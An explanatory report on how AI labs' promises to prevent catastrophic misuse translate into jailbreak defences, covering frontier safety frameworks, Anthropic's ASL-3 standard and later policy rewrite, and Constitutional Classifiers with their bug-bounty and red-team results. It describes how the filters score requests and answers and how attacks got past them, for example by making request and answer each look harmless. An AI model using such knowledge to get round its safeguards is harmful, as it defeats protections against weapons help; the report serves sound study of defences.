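# What AI labs' promises to prevent catastrophic misuse require of jailbreak defences

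## What the labs promise and what a jailbreak is

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to keep those models from giving anyone serious help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. Under most of their published policies, a company may release a model that is able to help with such a weapon, provided that its safeguards keep the help from people who would misuse it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so whether a company can keep its promise after releasing such a model depends on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

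### Misuse and safeguards

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to help cause mass casualties or very large damage. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, gives the example of a terrorist or state using a model to create a bioweapon. On misuse, the companies' policies mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. The concern in both cases is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools already available. A model that recites a textbook gives hardly any uplift, but one that helps somebody without laboratory training correct a failed experiment might give a great deal.

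Because it is hard to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, developers rely more on safeguards around a model that still has it. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the difficulties. Vaccine research and weapons work use the same biology, so removing all of it would badly damage the model for legitimate users. A model can also assemble a harmful ability from texts that are individually harmless. Methods meant to erase knowledge after training may be reversible with modest effort.

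The innermost safeguard is refusal training, in which the company uses examples and human feedback to train the model to decline dangerous requests. The company also runs classifiers, separate automated systems that check requests, answers or the model's internal signals and block what looks dangerous. Monitoring works more slowly. Staff and software search past conversations for patterns of misuse, and the company can ban the accounts responsible. Trusted access gives vetted users, such as a security firm testing a client's network, capabilities or looser safeguards that the public does not get.

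Companies combine these layers because each one misses some attacks, an approach they call defence in depth. If each of three layers misses one attack in ten, and the misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets through all three. But a disguise that gets past the classifier may well get past the model too, and if the same attacks beat every layer, one in ten still gets through. This is a reason to test the layers together as well as individually, and the Forum recommends both. Defence in depth also depends on the company keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to itself, since anyone who has them can run the model without the layers around it.

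A classifier works from the text of a request, usually with little information about who sent it. A request to find a flaw in software reads much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company handles this for a model with strong hacking skills. Its classifiers are set to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A harmless request that gets blocked is a false positive, and a company that tightens its classifiers against jailbreaks will generally have to accept more false positives.

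### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

In the same post, Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much restricted behaviour they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within the safety margin, where the content is very probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks an entire class of dangerous behaviours.

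Breadth matters because making a weapon takes many steps, and a trick that works on only one question won't get an attacker through the rest. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting accurate, harmful information out of a model across the many exchanges that a harmful project needs, as opposed to a one-off toxic remark. The speaker leads a team that does red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards in order to find weaknesses) for most of the leading labs. Testers differ on what counts as universal, e.g. on how many forbidden questions a technique must unlock and how detailed the answers must be, so two reports of "no universal jailbreak found" may describe rather different results.

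### The promises, from Bletchley to Seoul

The companies first set out their safety policies side by side in autumn 2023, after the UK Technology Secretary asked leading developers to publish them ahead of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Six companies did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day, the government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a menu of nine practices. Under one of them, "responsible capability scaling", a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. These steps are also the core of the companies' later promises. Many leading companies had committed to six of the other practices that July, but those six did not include preventing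 and monitoring misuse, which the government proposed as an addition.

Only Anthropic had by then published a scaling policy of this kind, as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, noted when it graded the companies' answers. Anthropic's chief executive explained the policy in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). If a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not deploy it or train a stronger one until certain safeguards are in place. Amodei said that if a model could be of operational use in a CBRN attack, the deployed version must "never" produce information that would help with one, even when world experts in the field and AI engineers work together to extract it. He added that this would take research breakthroughs. A week earlier his co-founder Jared Kaplan had said, in City AM's *Anthropic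 founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety*, that people could get around the guardrails of "basically every AI model out there".

The promise became common in May 2024, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments are voluntary, do not contain the word "jailbreak", and include only a few phrases about safeguards. Signatories agree to consider "the efficacy of implemented mitigations" against foreseeable misuse and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also agree not to develop or deploy a model at all "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". This last commitment is the strictest, and whether it applies depends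 on how well the mitigations work. The signatories judge that themselves and set their own thresholds, with input from governments and other "trusted actors" as appropriate.

Each signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In these frontier safety frameworks, a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, four more companies had joined the commitments, bringing the total to twenty, and METR counted twelve published frameworks. At least eight signatories therefore still had none, some time after the deadline.

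All twelve frameworks contain measures against misuse of a deployed model. All but Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. A slightly different nine state conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. The companies also revise their frameworks, which the Seoul text allows if they explain the changes publicly. For example, METR's survey quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and a later copy of METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1. California now requires large developers to publish a framework.

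### From threshold to repair

The stronger frameworks differ, but they follow the same steps. The company sets a threshold, states what safeguards a model beyond it must have, gathers evidence that the safeguards meet the requirement, decides whether to release the model, and responds when a safeguard fails. Each step requires someone to make a judgement that no measurement can settle.

To apply a threshold, a company has to decide what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help with a weapon, and then whether a model's test scores amount to it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast such capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the risk directly and which they regard as more principled. A risk threshold might be, for instance, that a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by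 more than a set number of percentage points. In 2023 the British government wanted thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" whether a model had met them, but it conceded in the same passage that no fixed set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably enough. Companies also have an interest in the result, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists as one difficulty that they may underestimate risks, knowingly or not, to stay below a threshold.

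Jailbreaks already matter at this stage. A model that refuses testers' questions will look less capable than it is, and as METR points out, a jailbreak discovered later could still unlock the hidden ability. Careful testers therefore examine a version of the model that almost never refuses. In seven of the twelve frameworks, the labs say they intend to draw out a model's full capabilities in this or a similar way.

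The safeguard requirement leaves open whom the safeguards must stop. The framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, sets out levels of protection. At one level, even a determined actor should not be able to "reliably" get CBRN weapons advice. The next level covers sophisticated jailbreak attempts, and the top level covers concerted attempts with state support. Amazon likewise writes of preventing "reliable elicitation" by malicious actors. Under that wording, a single leaked answer would presumably not count as a failure and ten in a row presumably would, but the word "reliable" leaves the threshold between them unclear.

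Evidence comes mainly from red-teaming. Whoever designs the test must choose how skilled the attackers are, how long they work, what access they have and what they must extract for the attempt to count. A failed attack shows only that the defences withstood that amount of effort. Computer Weekly reported that the time the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The early models would have failed a one-hour test and the later ones would have passed it, even though AISI broke those too.

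The release decision depends on residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Under the Seoul text, a company proceeds only if it "assess[es]" that this risk stays below its threshold, so the company that wants to sell the model also judges how risky it is. Outsiders may test and advise, but in OpenAI's framework, for example, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept residual risks.

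After releasing a model, a company has to find out about jailbreaks and decide which to treat as urgent. The British menu of 2023 has firms receive reports of jailbreaks much as software firms receive reports of security flaws. The analogy is imperfect because, as Anthropic observes, software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. Software firms also share a standard scale for rating the severity of flaws, while AI companies, by Anthropic's account, still had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is in June 2026.

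### Four things a promise could demand

A promise to prevent catastrophic misuse could require that no jailbreak exists, that jailbreaks are hard to find, that they add little to what an attacker could already do, or that the company fixes them quickly. These requirements need different defences and tests, and a company can meet one while failing another.

Amodei's "never" in 2023 amounted to a claim that no jailbreak exists. A single successful jailbreak refutes such a claim, and no finite amount of testing can establish it. The leading developers do not make this claim today. Anthropic now calls it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, and expects people to find some in its own models. The Frontier Model Forum, writing about its members' practice, treats the reliability of refusal training as an open question. Frameworks instead refer to risk that is "acceptable"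 or that safeguards "sufficiently minimize". A stronger claim would be hard to defend, because UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The effort a jailbreak takes is easier to measure, and claims about it are easier to defend. AISI found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, at least for certain kinds of malicious request. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) converted effort into dollars and found no universal jailbreak for two leading models below an estimated $14,000. That would deter a lone hobbyist but hardly a group with funds. The cost also falls mainly on whoever finds the jailbreak first. If that person publishes it, the next attacker pays almost nothing until the company responds.

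If the requirement is that a model provide little uplift, a jailbreak can exist and even be easy to use, as long as its answers are no better than what the attacker could get elsewhere. To check this, a company must compare the jailbroken answers with search engines, textbooks and other available models, and must specify whether the assumed attacker is a novice or an expert. Anthropic notes that the comparison shifts over time. As public tools improve, the same jailbreak becomes less serious even if the safeguards stay the same. It can also become more serious if the company puts a more capable model behind safeguards with a known weakness.

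Rapid remediation means finding and fixing a working jailbreak before it can contribute to serious harm. This requirement suits misuse that takes weeks of work and many exchanges with the model, as making a biological weapon plausibly would. It is less suited to cyberattacks where the attacker can get what he needs in one session. Anthropic says it and its partners aim to be the first to find major jailbreaks and to fix them before malicious users can exploit them. That requires monitoring, outside testers and a channel for reports, because attackers have no reason to tell the company about jailbreaks that work.

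## Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit. Its central promise was not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. To make this general promise more definite for its staff, the company defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of technical and operational measures that become stricter as models become more capable. Each level has a deployment standard, which covers misuse by people with access to the model, and a security standard, which covers theft of the model's weights.

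ASL-3 requires much more than ASL-2, the baseline, which Anthropic could meet with a usage policy, refusal training, some automated detection and a way for people to report jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when the company first applied ASL-3. Under that version, a model needed ASL-3 once it reached a threshold called CBRN-3, meaning it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, applied to models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic expected such models to require ASL-4, which it had not yet defined.

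Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Testers also had to examine a version of the model without its refusal training.

Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks but committed to keep assessing the risk. *Responsible Scaling*, an early critique from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had recommended that Anthropic and other companies set separate thresholds for biological and cyber misuse.

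### The seven criteria

To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, Anthropic had to show that its measures made it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The policy lists seven criteria for showing this, which describe results and let Anthropic choose the methods. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped a more detailed list of controls in October 2024 so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more.

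The standard first requires threat modelling. Anthropic must make a "compelling case" that it has mapped the ways an adversary could catastrophically misuse the model, and must revise the map over time. The map determines what a jailbreak defence looks for. If it leaves out a route to a weapon, the company won't train its classifiers on that route and its red-teamers won't try it, so the defence can pass every later test without blocking that route.

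Defence in depth requires a series of layers, each designed to catch attempts that got past the previous ones. Refusal training alone would therefore fail the standard, however well it worked. Anthropic gives the example of a high overall recall rate, meaning that the safeguards catch a large share of harmful requests, but it doesn't specify a rate or a number of layers. It also does not require evidence that the layers miss different attacks.

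The red-teaming criterion is the most directly relevant to jailbreaks. Testing must show that attackers with realistic access and resources are "highly unlikely" to consistently get dangerous information from the model. The information counts only if it "greatly increases" their capacity for catastrophic harm beyond what other tools already give them. The criterion combines two of the demands described earlier, that jailbreaks be hard to find and that they provide little uplift. It applies only to systems open to the general public.

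The standard requires rapid remediation on the assumption that some jailbreaks will succeed. Anthropic must find and fix them "promptly enough" that the system as a whole does not meaningfully increase an adversary's ability to cause catastrophic harm. Its examples include patching quickly, keeping logs and being able to call in law enforcement.

The monitoring criterion requires Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk, and then to review the system at a "reasonable cadence". A defence that blocks most attacks but cannot detect the rest would not pass. Specifying the evidence beforehand makes it harder for Anthropic to change the standard after seeing the results, although the criterion does not require it to publish what it specified.

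Anthropic must set conditions for reducing the safeguards for trusted users and show that other controls, such as vetting and logging, provide "equivalent levels of assurance". Someone who steals or abuses an exempted account does not need a jailbreak, so the security of these accounts is part of the defence.

The last criterion, third-party environments, requires Anthropic to document that its models meet all the other criteria even when a partner, such as a cloud provider, hosts them with different safeguards. Attackers will presumably use a model wherever its safeguards are weakest.

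### The activation for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed CBRN-3, but it could no longer rule this out. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks on acquiring a virus. Some outside red-teamers also reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, improved less and stayed at ASL-2.

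Anthropic had decided to prepare the protections after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so that it would have them ready before they became necessary and could start improving them early. It reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that this lower standard was enough.

The CBRN-3 threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic at first aimed its new classifiers only at biological weapons and was still considering whether to extend them to some of the others. It also did not aim to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere had advised that making such weapons takes a great deal of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently depends on one or more bottleneck steps. A model would therefore help mainly through repeated exchanges over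 a long time, so Anthropic concluded that it should focus on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact.

This reasoning is plausible, but outsiders can check only part of it. Anthropic withheld the specific threat models it prioritised, to avoid encouraging anyone to act on them. This precaution is sensible, but it means readers have to trust the company on the first criterion, which determines what all the others cover.

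In October 2024, Anthropic had described most of the layers as non-binding plans. The main layer in the 2025 deployment was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both requests and answers. Monitoring after the fact was more accurate but came too late to stop an answer. Anthropic paid outsiders through a bug bounty to report universal jailbreaks, and hired specialists to watch public forums and black markets for them. When one was found, the company aimed to reinforce the classifiers against it within "days to weeks". Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

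The activation report includes a table that matches each of the seven criteria to one or more measures, as evidence that the safeguards met the standard. For red-teaming, it lists tests during development, tests before deployment and the bug bounty. Anthropic reports that finding a universal jailbreak took experts significant effort, and that some of the jailbreaks made the model much less capable. The tests also revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and the company says it identified effective fixes for them. It says it believes the measures are robust in the sense the policy requires, and refers readers to a separate safeguards report for the fuller argument.

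The table shows that Anthropic did something under every heading, but not that each measure worked well enough. Some of the testing was also indirect. The bounty before the launch tested the new classifiers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it gave good evidence about the classifiers but weaker evidence about how they would work with Opus 4. Anthropic was fairly open about such limits, writing that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect" and that it was not claiming total assurance.

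### What would count as a breach

Under the red-teaming criterion, getting one accurate and dangerous answer out of Claude Opus 4 is not a breach, because it doesn't show that the method works consistently. A technique that works every time but makes the model's answers too muddled to be useful isn't a breach either, because it doesn't greatly increase what an attacker can do. A universal jailbreak that yields good answers but takes a team of specialists several months to develop may or may not be a breach, depending on whether such a team counts as realistic. A technique would clearly be a breach if an amateur could learn it, it produced detailed and accurate help across a whole weapons project, and it kept working long enough to matter.

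"Highly unlikely" isn't defined numerically, and it isn't clear whether the phrase applies to each attacker or to all of them together. If a hundred capable attackers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak, each is highly unlikely to succeed, but the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Anyone who succeeds can then share the technique with the rest.

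Anthropic explains in a footnote to the criterion that it deliberately does not fix the hours of testing, the level of access or the pass mark, because a principled pass mark would depend on how good its monitoring is and how fast it can respond. This is reasonable, since a filter that fails for a day every year may well be safer than one that fails for six months every second year. But Anthropic can always offset a poor result under one criterion with confidence in another, and outsiders have no fixed threshold for judging that the safeguards as a whole have failed.

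What counts as "promptly enough" depends on how long an attacker would need access to the model to get real help with a weapon. Anthropic listed this among the open questions in its threat modelling.

Other parts of the policy do contain numbers, and Anthropic has reported precisely on them. The ASL-3 security standard anticipates that roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees will work on security, and in May 2025 the figure was 5.2 per cent. Anthropic's (2026) page on the policy's history lists where the company fell short of the first version, including a round of evaluations it finished three days after a three-month deadline. The deployment criteria contain no numbers that would allow a shortfall to be measured this exactly. Anthropic concluded from its review of these shortfalls that its policies needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

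Without a numerical threshold, two people decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under version 2.2, staff write a Safeguards Report arguing that they are, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination". The officer also interprets the policy. The company tells the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, of the decision before going ahead, but does not need their approval. It would generally also ask for internal and outside comments, and it must reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

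If the two officials found that the safeguards fell short, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or switching to a weaker model for some subjects. If it could not, it had to withdraw the model, though it expected to do so only rarely. According to another footnote, training could continue if Anthropic met the security standard, even if it did not meet the deployment standard, so a failed jailbreak defence could not by itself stop the company from building a stronger model.

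### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It had revised the text four times by 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect.

Version 3.4 keeps the misuse safeguards in a different form. Instead of the seven criteria, it has a table of what Anthropic itself plans to do at each capability threshold and what it recommends for the whole industry. Two of the thresholds, which Anthropic elsewhere calls CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. CBRN-3 also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, which no longer have a threshold.

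A model crosses the CB-1 threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 when a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, and take a novel weapon from design to use. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026 to match the threat more closely.

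For models past CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This is easier to check than a standard of "highly unlikely", since a tester can run the same attacks against the old and new classifiers. But the benchmark stays fixed while the models the classifiers protect become more capable.

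The recommendation for the industry at CB-1 is stronger. A developer should make a strong case that its measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". The word "sustainably" still leaves room for rapid remediation, because a jailbreak that the company closes quickly does not count. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it, citing attackers who keep adapting.

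Anthropic's plan for itself and its recommendation differ more at CB-2 than at CB-1. It recommends safeguards strong enough that even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and work on early detection that it will share with policymakers. It does not repeat its statement under CB-1 that it expects to meet the industry standard. ASL-3 was meant to keep people with an undergraduate degree from getting help with weapons, and Anthropic does not explain why filters of the same strength should stop a well-funded team of PhDs.

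No threshold in the table deals specifically with cyberattacks. The classifiers that Anthropic later put around Claude Fable 5 to block help with hacking, and its access scheme for security professionals, therefore go beyond what the policy's thresholds require. In October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the company reorganised that scheme into three tiers with progressively fewer restrictions. The top tier is for a small group of organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, and the US government helps vet them.

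### The pledge to pause

The largest change in version 3.0 was the removal of Anthropic's unconditional commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful developer stops while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful will determine how fast AI advances. The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

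The argument applies better to training than to jailbreaks. A company that keeps a model from the public until its filter works loses revenue and perhaps some influence, but it can still use the model for research while it waits. The delay protects hardly anyone if a competitor already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because attackers will use that model instead. But when a company's model is the most capable available, there is usually no such competitor.

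The remaining promises are conditional. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those past the threshold for automating AI research. A model could therefore cross CB-1 and CB-2, and its jailbreak defence could fail, without triggering either promise.

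A clarification in version 3.1 states that the company can still pause when it chooses to, and it has done so. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reports that it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026 to strengthen security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that whether people can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic that November for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If they are right, Anthropic helped create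 the competitive pressure that it gives as its reason for dropping the pledge.

### Risk Reports and outside checks

In place of the firmer pledge, Anthropic offers more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers all its publicly deployed models and estimates the risk that remains after safeguards. The company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model seems to add little to the risk from competitors' models. If a comparison with competitors is a major reason for a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide.

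These reports give outsiders more to examine than the old policy guaranteed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, records the changes to the CB-2 threshold since the previous edition. But Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. Between reports, a new model gets its own risk analysis only if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

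Outside review is mandatory in even fewer cases. Anthropic must obtain it when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions, or when the Trust asks for it. A separate annual review by a third party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were good. IAPS had wanted companies to commit to outside scrutiny of whether their evaluation methods work.

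Alongside the reports, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would match or beat all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It based this on its own comparison of an automated system with bounties run on its biological classifiers between April and September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) adds that the system found weaknesses in the classifiers within 48 hours. A stronger automated attacker should make Anthropic's red-teaming more informative, particularly about the well-funded teams covered by CB-2. However, the speed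 of the attack also suggests that the filter at the centre of the ASL-3 protections still had weaknesses.

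## Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filter against jailbreaks

Constitutional Classifiers, the filter at the centre of the ASL-3 protections, are language models that Anthropic trains to recognise dangerous requests and answers. They are named after the "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content that the company uses to produce the training data. Anthropic's researchers published the first version in January 2025 and one that needs much less computing power a year later. They tested both mainly by paying people to break them.

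### How the filter works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of allowed and forbidden categories, called a constitution. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbids helping someone acquire, purify or scale up production of restricted chemicals. Classifiers trained without the allowed categories block many more harmless requests. For the version it deployed with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added a middle category for uses that could be permissible but are also relevant to its threat models.

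The researchers then turn the list into examples. They use a "helpful-only" model, one without refusal training, to write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They produce more examples by translating and rewording these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model generate new attacks, and add harmless requests collected from contractors. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to wait for real weapons requests to train on. It can cover a new threat by rewriting the constitution, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers.

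Anthropic then trains two classifiers on this material. The input classifier checks the request, and the output classifier checks the answer while the model is still producing it, because users can read the text as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate goes above a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

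Let y = 1 if the whole answer is harmful, and let t₁ … tₖ be its first k tokens. The classifier estimates p(y = 1 | t₁ … tₖ), and training penalises the gap between this estimate and y at every k. As training goes on, the researchers gradually replace the estimate at k with the highest estimate up to k. This matches how they use the classifier, since a single high score ends the answer.

The researchers first set limits on false positives. They then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. For example, on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, the filter could raise the share of wrongly blocked requests by at most half a percentage point. How well the filter resists jailbreaks therefore depends partly on how many harmless requests Anthropic is willing to block.

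### Tests of the first generation

Anthropic tested three versions of this filter in different ways, and the results are easy to confuse. The first test was a bug bounty on a prototype that covered CBRN weapons and protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of them actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic speaks of more than 3,000 hours. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it yielded answers to all ten, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. A language model graded the answers against a checklist.

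None of the 113 reports met this standard, though nine answered more than six questions. When the researchers required full detail instead of half, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining reports. One report that had seemed to succeed completely relied on a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending participants up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

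The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai. *Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that this strictness made attackers easier to stop. It adds that participants might have found stronger attacks with better incentives, because an answer only had to reach half of full detail to earn the bounty.

The researchers tested the layers of defence on a sample of the participants' prompts. With refusal training alone, 14 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But a model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer to only about 16 per cent of these prompts, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filter.

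Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the bounty's goal was a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a novice needs reliable answers at nearly every step of a long process. If a project has ten steps and the attacker has an independent 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This is a good argument about a novice who depends on the model throughout, but it is weaker for someone who already knows nine of the steps and needs help only with the tenth.

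The automated test used a lighter version, with classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the study, the company generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent and increased compute by 23.7 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

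An attack succeeded in this test if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, including two distinct harmful ones. The researchers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that got answers to all ten test questions. The low refusal figure applies only to the chemical weapons version. Sharma and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of about 1.74 per cent on ordinary traffic when they used the improved method with the prototype's wider CBRN constitution.

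Anthropic then held a public test from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which anyone could try to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by the filter, answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all eight questions with one strategy. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. It called another borderline, partly because the participant had to modify it substantially for some questions.

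Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real deployment. An automatic grader told participants straight away whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally have investigated users who kept triggering them. Both points are fair, but participants had only a week, and Anthropic did not announce prize money until the third day.

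Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later summarised this work, mentioning a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak. That bounty was presumably the demonstration, since the bounty on the prototype produced no universal jailbreaks.

### The second generation

The older design did worse as testing continued. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested their own implementation of it. Red-teamers found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of these were universal in the stricter sense that they got answers to all eight questions. The red-teamers estimated that these four took 27 hours to find on average.

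In the old design, the input classifier saw only the request and the output classifier saw only the answer, so an attack could succeed if each looked harmless on its own. Such attacks tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, but 49 per cent under one of these attacks and 32.3 per cent under another. The researchers worry about the difference between the scores under the two attacks, because it suggests that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

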